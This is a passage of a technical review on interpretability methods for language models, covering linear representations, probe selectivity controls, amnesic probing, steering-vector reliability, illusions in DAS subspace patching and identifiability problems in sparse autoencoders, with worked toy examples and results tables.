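Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proved how measuring a concept relates to intervening on it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. If the differences between the output vectors for king and queen, man and woman, and similar pairs all point the same way, their shared direction measures the concept, because the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are proportional to its inner product with the model's final hidden state h. A direction for intervening on the concept must have a positive inner product with this measuring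 direction and a zero inner product with the measuring direction of every concept that can vary independently of the target. Without the zero condition, an intervention that makes the next word female might also make it French.

In the two-signal example, the measuring directions are (1, −1) for c and (0, 1) for n. The vector (1, 0) is a valid intervention direction for c because its dot product is 1 with (1, −1) and 0 with (0, 1). The probe vector (1, −1) is not valid because its dot product with (0, 1) is −1 instead of 0.

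Park and colleagues connect the two kinds of direction through what they call a causal inner product. It replaces the ordinary product u·v with uᵀMv, where the matrix M is chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Multiplying a measuring direction by M then gives the intervention direction. They estimate M as the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors. In the two-signal example, M is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) that converted the probe into the writing direction above. Haufe and colleagues obtain this matrix from the activations, and Park and colleagues obtain it from the word vectors used to read them.

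As with rotations of the residual stream, changing the word vectors can offset any invertible linear transformation of the activations, so the model's probabilities stay the same. Unlike rotations, most of these transformations change the angles between concept directions. The ordinary inner product therefore has no special status here, and a low cosine similarity between two concept directions is not enough to show that the model represents the concepts separately.

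In their experiments with Llama 2 7B, word pairs shared a direction for 26 of 27 concepts, the exception being the relation of a thing to its part. The French-to-Spanish direction, estimated from word pairs, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, but the male–female direction did not. Adding the male–female intervention direction after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. Across their test contexts, this intervention did not change the model's preference between "king" and "King".

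This is good evidence that a concept can have one direction for measuring it and another for controlling it, with a known formula linking the two. But the theorems cover only the last layer. Most probing and steering happens in the middle of the model, where the computation after the intervention is nonlinear, and Park and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Information that the model may not use

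In the last row of the table, the model does not use a concept that a probe can read perfectly. Experiments suggest that something like this happens in trained networks, but they have needed careful controls because a probe can be accurate for uninteresting reasons.

A probe can predict a concept accurately because the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe can succeed on this control task only by memorising each word's tag. They call the difference between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks its selectivity.

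| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the neural network probe could have achieved its score largely by memorising. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes are more accurate on the first layer because it makes it easier to tell which word is present.

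*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are too unlike language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb but has one fixed tag in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. A control has to match the shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore used a control that shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat this control, with an average AUROC gain of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

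High selectivity shows that the information comes from the activations and not from the probe, but like any probing result, it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether probes can predict a property that a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes on one of these networks still predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on sentences that varied in tense.

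Much of this information came from word embeddings trained earlier on other text. With randomly initialised embeddings, accuracy fell to about 63%, again whether or not tense could have been useful. In an artificial task with strings of letters, the networks also encoded the presence of a randomly inserted letter, and larger networks did so more than smaller ones. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that networks encode some properties incidentally, though the networks they studied were small and predate transformers. Hu and colleagues describe a parallel in neuroscience, where researchers could decode an object's category from many human visual areas, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

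### Removing a property to see whether the model needs it

A more direct test is to remove the property and measure how the model's predictions change. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this in BERT's final layer. The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict a property, projected out the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what remained. They repeated this until no classifier did better than guessing the most common class, then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

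Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe on BERT that could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer. They removed 36 directions to erase this information, and BERT's word-prediction accuracy went from 94.0% to 94.2%. When they hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its original training, accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 56.9%. They suggest that BERT might use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much word-prediction accuracy fell when the property was removed.

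Removing grammatical roles cut accuracy to 7%, and removing detailed parts of speech cut it to 12%. But these removals took 738 and 585 directions out of a 768-dimensional space, so they also destroyed a lot of information besides grammar.

The two-signal example shows how repeated probing can do this. Projecting out the probe (1, −1) leaves (n + c/2, n + c/2). The old probe now outputs zero, but both coordinates still contain some of c. A second round removes (1, 1), which erases n along with the rest of c. Projecting out the writing direction (1, 0) instead leaves (0, n), which removes c in one step and preserves n.

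Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with more careful methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the mean of that class and the mean of all the others. They compared the effect of each removal with that of removing the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

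| Property removed | Repeated probing | Random control | Mean projection | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three properties, repeated probing did less damage than removing random directions, so it gave no evidence that BERT used those properties. Mean projection did more damage than its control every time, even though it removed at most 45 directions. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a concept, gave similar results. BERT's last layer seems to use grammar to predict words, but much less than the original figures implied.

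Dobrzeniecka and colleagues could not retest phrase boundaries because the data were not available, but their criticism hardly weakens that result. If a method tends to remove too much and accuracy still doesn't fall, that is stronger evidence that BERT doesn't need the property at that point. The remaining doubt is whether BERT uses the information in a nonlinear form, which none of these methods is designed to remove.

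### How reliably do steering vectors work?

Steering directly tests whether a direction controls the model's behaviour. The standard method takes pairs of prompts, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and averages the differences between their activations. Because the result is a difference in means, it estimates a writing direction but also includes anything else that differs consistently between the prompts.

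A steering vector can work on average yet have the opposite effect on many individual inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering vectors in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and opinions. For each question, they measured how much the model's preference for the target answer rose as they added more of the vector. The vector worked on most questions in some datasets, but in several others it lowered that preference on almost half the questions.

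Part of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour, since some vectors worked better when the target answer was option A and others when it was option B. Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they made the vectors, so a simple imbalance in the data can't explain this. Much of the variation remained unexplained. They suggest that some behaviours may not have a linear representation, or may be several behaviours that the model treats separately.

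Steering vectors usually still worked when Tan and colleagues changed the instructions in the prompt, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people mostly want to use steering to produce behaviour that a model wouldn't otherwise show.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for warning signs of unreliable steering in 36 datasets with the same Llama model. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual prompt pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the steering direction separated examples with the behaviour from examples without it. Both are easy to check before using a vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents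 the behaviour.

### Can a concept have more than one direction?

Some concepts need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found circular representations in language models, including one for the days of the week. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A probe on this direction could detect Mondays perfectly but couldn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday. Its accuracy on Mondays wouldn't reveal the second dimension.

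Steering with a fixed vector also can't move every day forward by one, because that requires a rotation. Adding (−0.38, 0.78) turns Monday into Tuesday, but adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is still closest to Thursday and has moved slightly towards Wednesday.

Even when one dimension is enough, several directions may work equally well. In the table above, suppose the later layers compute h₁ − h₂. Adding (1, 0) and adding (0, −1) both raise the result by 1, although the two vectors are perpendicular. They differ by (1, 1), and adding that vector leaves h₁ − h₂ unchanged.

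Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that many different steering vectors normally have the same effect on a model's output. To a first approximation, a small steering vector v changes the output by Jv, where J is the matrix of the output's gradients. Any vector that J maps to zero can be added to v without changing this effect. However, their proof shows less than their definition of equivalence requires, because J depends on the input, and two vectors that have the same effect on one prompt may have different effects on another.

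They also tested the idea on five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to a steering vector made little difference, with average effect sizes of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. This is weak evidence, because most random vectors have little effect on any particular trait. The added vector also barely changes the steering vector's direction if the steering vector is much longer. For a steering vector of length 5, the cosine similarity between the original and the sum is 0.98.

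A better test by Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the difference in means with the direction of greatest variance in the same activations. The cosine similarity of the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, depending on the trait and model, but the resulting texts never differed by more than 0.25 standard deviations on the trait. This comparison is informative only if both vectors clearly change the behaviour, since two vectors with no effect would also produce similar texts. The negative values mean little, because the sign of a direction of greatest variance is arbitrary.

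Braun's results support the same conclusion with fewer complications. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, and these steered it about equally well. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the direction the model uses, because several other vectors would also work. Measuring more outputs narrows the choice. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, −1) have the same effect on c, but measuring n distinguishes them because only (0, −1) changes it.

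Claims about "the direction" of a concept depend on which version of the linear representation hypothesis is meant, and this often goes unstated. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it, and treats them as separate versions of the hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

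### When a simple direction is good enough

Many uses of directions don't require finding the direction the model itself uses. An accurate probe is enough to flag a certain kind of text, even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects. If seven different vectors each make answers more formal, any of them will work for that purpose. Simple methods such as linear probes and mean projection have a good record on practical tasks like these, and researchers have also found directions that make a model refuse requests. Joshi and colleagues, who want interpretability claims to meet causal standards, acknowledge such successes and describe a growing "pragmatic" movement that judges methods by measurable results instead of by whether they explain the model.

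This defence is convincing for inputs like those in the tests but weaker for new ones, because a probe can fail even if the model represents the concept as before. The probe (1, −1) works because n appears equally in both coordinates. If h₂ were 2n on some new kind of text, the probe would output c − n, although the model would still write c along (1, 0). Steering has a similar problem when the test measures only the target behaviour, because the vector may also change n. Someone who only needs a working monitor or steering vector can deal with both problems by testing on relevant inputs and checking for relevant side effects, without finding out which direction the model uses.

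## Can patching a direction produce an effect the network does not use?

Researchers can search for a direction that changes the answer in the expected way when its value is replaced with the value from another input. Unlike training a probe to predict a concept, this tests cause and not just correlation. But a patched direction can work through a part of the network that does nothing on ordinary inputs, and a direction trained for its effect can change the output more than patching the whole activation does.

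### Subspace patching and DAS

Suppose an activation has the value h_b on a base input and h_s on a source input. Subspace patching replaces only part of h_b with its source value. If the columns of a matrix P are perpendicular unit vectors, the patched activation is

h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b).

Multiplying the difference between the two activations, Δ = h_s − h_b, by Pᵀ gives its component along each column of P, and multiplying by P turns those components back into a vector. The part of the base activation perpendicular to the columns stays the same. For a single direction d, the formula becomes h_b + (d·Δ)d. If P has as many columns as the activation has entries, the result is h_s, which is whole-state patching.

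Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and co-workers introduced in 2023, learns P. Researchers write a simple algorithm that the model might follow, with an intermediate variable such as "which name came first". For each pair of inputs, they compute the algorithm's answer when this variable takes its value from the source input and everything else stays as in the base input. DAS applies the patch, compares the model's output with that answer and adjusts P by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed. The usual score is interchange accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the patched model gives the algorithm's answer.

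The loss used to train P depends only on the output, not on whether the model normally passes the variable along the columns of P or through some other route.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network that copies its input to show what can go wrong. Its weights into the three hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and its weights out of them are (0, 2, 1). An input x therefore gives h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

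Unit 1 copies the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it is zero on every input but would affect the output if it changed. Unit 3 carries the input's effect to the output. The table shows what happens when the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Patched direction | New h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
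| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching unit 1 or unit 2 alone doesn't change the output, but patching along their sum changes it exactly as patching unit 3 does. The sum differs between the two inputs because of unit 1, and it can affect the output because of unit 2. The patch therefore uses the difference in unit 1 to set unit 2 to 2, a value no input produces. Unit 3, which normally carries the signal, still holds its value from the old input.

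The labels in this example depend on the choice of axes. Makelov and colleagues point out that if we rotate the hidden layer, the sum direction can become the unit through which the input affects the output. The old unit 3 is then a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one. In a linear network, there is no reason to prefer one description over the other. They argue that real models are different, because an equivalent rotation would have to mix MLP activations with residual stream activations, and these components have different functions.

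### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small, on the indirect object identification task. After "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record in the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes almost nothing.

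DAS nevertheless found a direction in that MLP's activations, and patching it made the model behave partly as if the names had swapped places. The researchers measured how far each patch reduced the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100% means the two logits are equal on average, and a larger one means the wrong name's logit is higher on average. For comparison, they also trained a direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

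| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons and its output has 768 entries, so the down-projection ignores at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations. The ignored part of the DAS direction can't affect the output, and yet removing it destroyed most of the effect. Patching the whole MLP even made the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, removing the ignored part made little difference. (No part of the stream is invisible to every later component, so for this column they used what three of the name-copying heads read. That explains why the ignored part still had a small effect.)

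The comparisons in the table are the main tests that Makelov and colleagues propose. They also suggest checking how much the inputs differ along each part of the direction. In the MLP, the part that later weights ignore separated the two word orders much better than the part they read, as one would expect if the ignored part were disconnected and the other dormant. They recommend running DAS in the residual stream, which every signal at a token must pass through, and confirming a direction by other means. For example, their residual stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads were most sensitive to, and they found which earlier heads wrote to their direction.

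Using more dimensions did not solve the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% once the researchers separated the parts the network ignores from the rest. They also trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the change it caused to the real MLP's output. This had an even stronger effect than the original direction, so the result depends more on the MLP's position in the network than on anything the MLP has learned.

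An MLP between two communicating components reads the residual stream, so its activations differ with the word order, including along dimensions that do not affect its output. Its down-projection can also write almost any vector to the stream, so some change in its activations will imitate the signal that the later heads read. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect most MLPs that lie on the path of a signal, but take no part in carrying it, to contain directions that combine these two properties.

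Single directions trained to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also lose their effect when the part of each direction that the down-projection ignores is removed. In layers 20 to 35, an intervention on one direction of the activations can closely imitate a ROME edit, and it needs the ignored part too. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. An edit can activate a dormant pathway through an MLP whether or not the fact is stored there.

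### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these are discoveries about distributed representations, and that a method for finding such representations should find them. The two sides of the dispute overlap, since Geiger, first author on the DAS paper, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

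One objection is that a test that removes the part of a direction the output ignores would reject even unit 3 of the small network. The direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output ignores, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which it reads. When Wu and colleagues put the second vector into the patching formula, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But the formula is for unit vectors, and this one has a length of about 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 gives an output of 5. In a footnote to their reply, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the original code rescales the vectors, but they wrongly expect this to make the problem worse.

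Even with the corrected calculation, the test doesn't work in this network, because the illusory direction passes too. The output reads only one direction, (0, 2, 1), so the part of any vector that it reads lies along that direction and always gives the full effect. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the down-projection reads 768 dimensions and the two DAS directions gave quite different results.

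The reply is right, more generally, that a good direction may have a large component that later layers do not use. Activations vary with the input in many ways, and later layers need not use all of this variation. Whether the charge of illusion holds depends on whether the patching effect relies on the unused component, as it mostly did in the MLP.

Wu and colleagues also think that the GPT-2 result is too weak to mislead anyone. The MLP direction changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of pairs, whereas they routinely get accuracies such as 85% in their own work with DAS. They add that a logit difference can fall by half when the probabilities barely change, for example when one drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is true, but GPT-2's average logit difference started at about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favor of the right name, and a fall of 46.7% leaves odds of about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues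 argue that several components contribute to the answer in this task, so a single one can matter without flipping it.

The two groups mostly agree on the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and concluded that the MLP carries almost no information about the order of the names. A researcher would have dismissed the MLP direction based on accuracy alone, but might have accepted it based on logits alone.

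Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each of those directions on a single pair of facts and evaluated it on the same pair. A direction trained this way can overfit, and it is evidence only for the algorithm "return the source's answer". This criticism applies less to the experiment on names, because its test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording.

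Makelov and colleagues admit that one could describe the MLP as containing two real signals that cancel out. In the small network, for example, the directions (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) change the output by +4 and −4, and patching both has no effect. Makelov's group finds this description implausible for GPT-2, because it would have to apply to MLPs all along the path, and even to one with random weights. Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure.

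Both can be right about the mathematics. The route through unit 2 exists in the weights, and the patch uses it. Whether a route that no input can activate belongs in an explanation of the network depends on what the explanation is for. It does not belong in an explanation of how GPT-2 picks a name in ordinary text, but it does belong in one of what someone with access to the activations could make the model do. Lamsiyah and colleagues take the first view and treat the case as a successful edit that does not identify the natural mechanism.

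### Unnatural activations and unlimited maps

Checking whether a patched activation looks like a natural one may not reliably catch dormant routes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compared patched and natural activations for patches along a difference in means, for SAEs and for DAS. In each case, the distribution of patched activations was further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from one another, even when the intervention had the intended effect on behaviour.

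Distance from natural activations can't separate good patches from bad ones, though. Natural activations in the small network lie on the line (x, 0, x). Patching unit 3 gives (1, 0, 5), which is 2.8 away from that line, and patching the illusory direction gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.4 away, so the better patch is farther from the line. The study therefore distinguishes harmless departures, which can't affect behaviour, from pernicious ones, which activate hidden pathways. The mismatch between units 1 and 3 after the first patch looks harmless, since the output ignores unit 1. The second patch gets its result by activating unit 2, which is 0 in natural activations.

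The risk grows if researchers patch something more flexible than a linear subspace. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) considered any invertible map. The method converts an activation into new coordinates, replaces some of them with those from the source input and converts the result back. They proved that with no limit on the map, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. Roughly, each input must produce a distinct activation, and the later layers must be able to produce every output. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm itself and output an activation that leads to the right answer.

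Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this is possible in practice. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on the task with names in randomly initialised language models. They also worked in the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task even after training. The maps needed for a perfect score did become simpler as training progressed, so a map's complexity seems to be somewhat informative. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

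Their theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, which is one reason to prefer DAS. But in their experiments, even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task. That would be surprising if a patch only transferred what the network had computed.

### Why a part can have a larger effect than the whole

The same oddity appears in the GPT-2 residual stream, where patching the direction found by DAS reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, while patching the whole activation, which includes that direction, reduced it by only 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen and argues that the excess comes mostly from the training objective. It uses whole-state patching as the reference for what the network itself does at a site, because this method involves no learning and transfers everything the network computed there.

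Let w be the gradient of the output measure at the patched site. To first order, adding a vector v to the activation changes the output by w·v. Split the difference Δ between the two activations into the patched part p = PPᵀΔ and the rest, r = Δ − p. Then

effect of the part + effect of the rest = w·p + w·r

= w·(p + r) = w·Δ = effect of the whole.

The effect of the part can therefore exceed the effect of the whole only if the rest has a negative effect. Suppose that Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), so the whole has an effect of 1. Patching along d = (0.8, 0.6) adds (0.64, 0.48) and has an effect of 1.12. The rest is (0.36, −0.48), with an effect of −0.12. The input never changes the second coordinate, but the patch does because d points partly along it. The rest cancels this change.

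If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole vector has no effect, but the same patch along the direction still has an effect of 0.48. This is the dormant-pathway illusion again. The input changes only the first coordinate and the output depends only on the second, but the direction has a component in each, so patching along it turns a difference in the first into a change in the second.

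For a single direction, the effect is (d·w)(d·Δ), so a large effect requires d to be reasonably close to both the gradient and the change in the activation. The best choice lies halfway between them. When the whole has a positive effect and the angle between w and Δ is θ, the largest possible effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times that of the whole. At 45° this is 1.21. In the three-unit network it is about 2.08, so some direction would push the output from 1 to 9.3 when the source input is 5. A training objective that always rewards a larger output would prefer that direction to unit 3 and to the illusory direction, both of which give 5.

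The excess can be much larger in language models. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output, for which the formula gives 3.3. Most of the change in the activation there therefore has little bearing on the choice between the answers, but a learned direction can turn some of it into an effect.

### Different objectives give different effects

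Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this account in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks from published sources. They measured effects as multiples of T, the change in the output when the whole input switches from base to source. Patching the whole state at the readout (the last layer's output at the final token) gives exactly T, because the input affects the answer only through that state.

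They trained DAS directions from the same random starting points with different objectives. With cross-entropy, the usual objective, DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the model is certain of the source's answer, so it keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the patch has matched the source run. A squared error that penalised effects above or below T removed nearly all of the excess. CDAS, a variant that matches the source run's probabilities for all next tokens, also ended near T.

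| Training objective | At the readout | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Medians of 1.64 to 3.00 T in different models | Median of 0.11 T above whole-state patching |
| Squared error aimed at T | Median of 3.0% from T | Median of 0.09 T above it |
| Squared error aimed at the site's whole-state effect | Same target as above | Close to it |

Inside the network, one site carries only part of the signal, so the effect of whole-state patching had to be measured separately at each site. In six small models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Using T as the target for the squared error no longer helped, because a single site shouldn't produce all of T, but using the site's own whole-state patching effect as the target did help.

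Patching a direction can produce a larger effect than patching the whole state even if the direction was not trained. Outside the task with names, a difference in means produced 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, summed over sites, and the gradient direction produced 0.93 times. The direction halfway between these two produced 2.11 times, an excess that the formula predicts. Makelov and colleagues trained their residual stream direction to maximise a logit difference, an objective that favours ever larger effects, so it is not surprising that its effect exceeded that of patching the whole activation.

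Alternatively, the effect of whole-state patching may be too low. If the source input differs from the base input in a second way that pushes the answer back, DAS might produce a larger effect by leaving out that difference. Several of the grammar tasks do change the noun along with its number, for example from "minister" to "senators". Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt these tasks so that only the number changed, and the median effects were still 1.20 to 2.14 T, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 T before. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

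However, in a version of the task with twenty possible names, no single direction reached T in any model. Subspaces with 16 or more dimensions did exceed it.

Much of the excess inside the networks comes from attention. How strongly later tokens attend to a site depends on its activation. Patching a learned direction can raise that attention even where the natural change in the activation hardly affects it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base values, 58% of the excess disappeared, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect.

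### A check against whole-state patching

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction should also report three comparisons.

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Inside the network, do this both for the site alone and for what it adds when another part of the sentence is patched with it, and use the context with the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
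3. If the learned direction has an effect but whole-state patching has none, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the patch with attention held fixed. The table shows the results of this check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, as it completes a film review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". The source for the patch is a negative version of the review. All values are multiples of T.

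| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Learned direction, attention fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

Patching the whole state has a larger effect at "sweet" in layer 8 than at "cherished" in layer 10. A researcher who saw only the effects of the learned directions would conclude that "cherished" matters more. Most of the learned direction's effect at "cherished" comes from attention that the natural change doesn't attract. At the readout, the model has no attention left to compute, so holding attention fixed makes no difference, and the excess effect comes entirely from the angle between the gradient and the change.

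Clear cases of the third kind are common, but their effects are mostly small. At 4,300 of the sites, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching showed no significant positive effect in either context. The median learned effect at these sites was 0.04 T, and nine in ten were below 0.43 T. CDAS produced such effects at 3,720 sites, so the comparison with whole-state patching is still necessary with a more moderate objective.

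For GPT-2, the check flags the MLP direction because patching the whole MLP moves the logits slightly the wrong way. It also flags an excess of about 14% for the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated. This excess doesn't make the residual stream direction wrong or undermine the other evidence for it, but it doesn't add to that evidence either.

The check compares only the sizes of effects, so it can miss an illusion whose effect happens to be the right size. For example, it would pass the illusory direction in the three-unit network, because patching that direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. Whole-state patching also measures only a net effect. If an activation contained two signals that the network computes and then cancels, the reference would be zero for both, so it could not show whether they were there.

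Inside the networks, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested single directions, patched only the last token of each part of the sentence and combined at most two parts, so the reference misses anything that needs three parts at once. They used base models without instruction tuning. The first-order theory works less well inside the networks than at the readout, and at 4,894 sites at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly through attention. The comparison only requires running the model with each patch and measuring the output, so it doesn't depend on that theory.

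## Do dictionary latents belong to the model or to the dictionary?

DAS selects a direction for its effect on the output, so it can find one that acts through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. An SAE is trained without information about the output, so it can't fail in quite this way. But many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so a latent may reflect the dictionary's training more than the model.

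### What the training objective leaves open

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse latents. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, recovering the model's own units is a separate goal, and no term in the loss measures it.

Two quite different dictionaries can have exactly the same loss. In a smaller version of the earlier example with colours and shapes, every input shows one of two colours and one of two shapes, always at the same strength. One dictionary has a latent for each colour and each shape, and another has a latent for each combination. Both have four latents and rebuild every activation perfectly, so a TopK SAE that allows two active latents per input has a loss of zero with either dictionary. A penalty on the sum of the latents' values would favour the dictionary of combinations.

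Researchers can check for this problem by generating the activations themselves, so that they know which features the activations contain. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, placed 3,200 features along random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none (BatchTopK found 3), although they explained about two thirds of the variance in the activations.

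In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs then explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So good reconstruction is not evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

TopK's success in the easier version shows that recovery is possible, but recovery may depend on settings whose correct values nobody knows for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of latents allowed per input rose from 20 to 50.

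### A "starts with S" latent that skips "short"

Concepts often form hierarchies. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed that a sparsity penalty favors SAEs that handle such pairs badly.

Let s and t be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short". The activation is s + t on the word "short" and s on other S-words. The natural dictionary has one latent for each vector, and both are active on "short". In the alternative dictionary, the second latent has the decoder vector (s + t)/√2, so it can reconstruct the activation on "short" by itself.

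| Dictionary | Latent 1 on "short" | Latent 2 on "short" | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Starts with S" absorbed into latent 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

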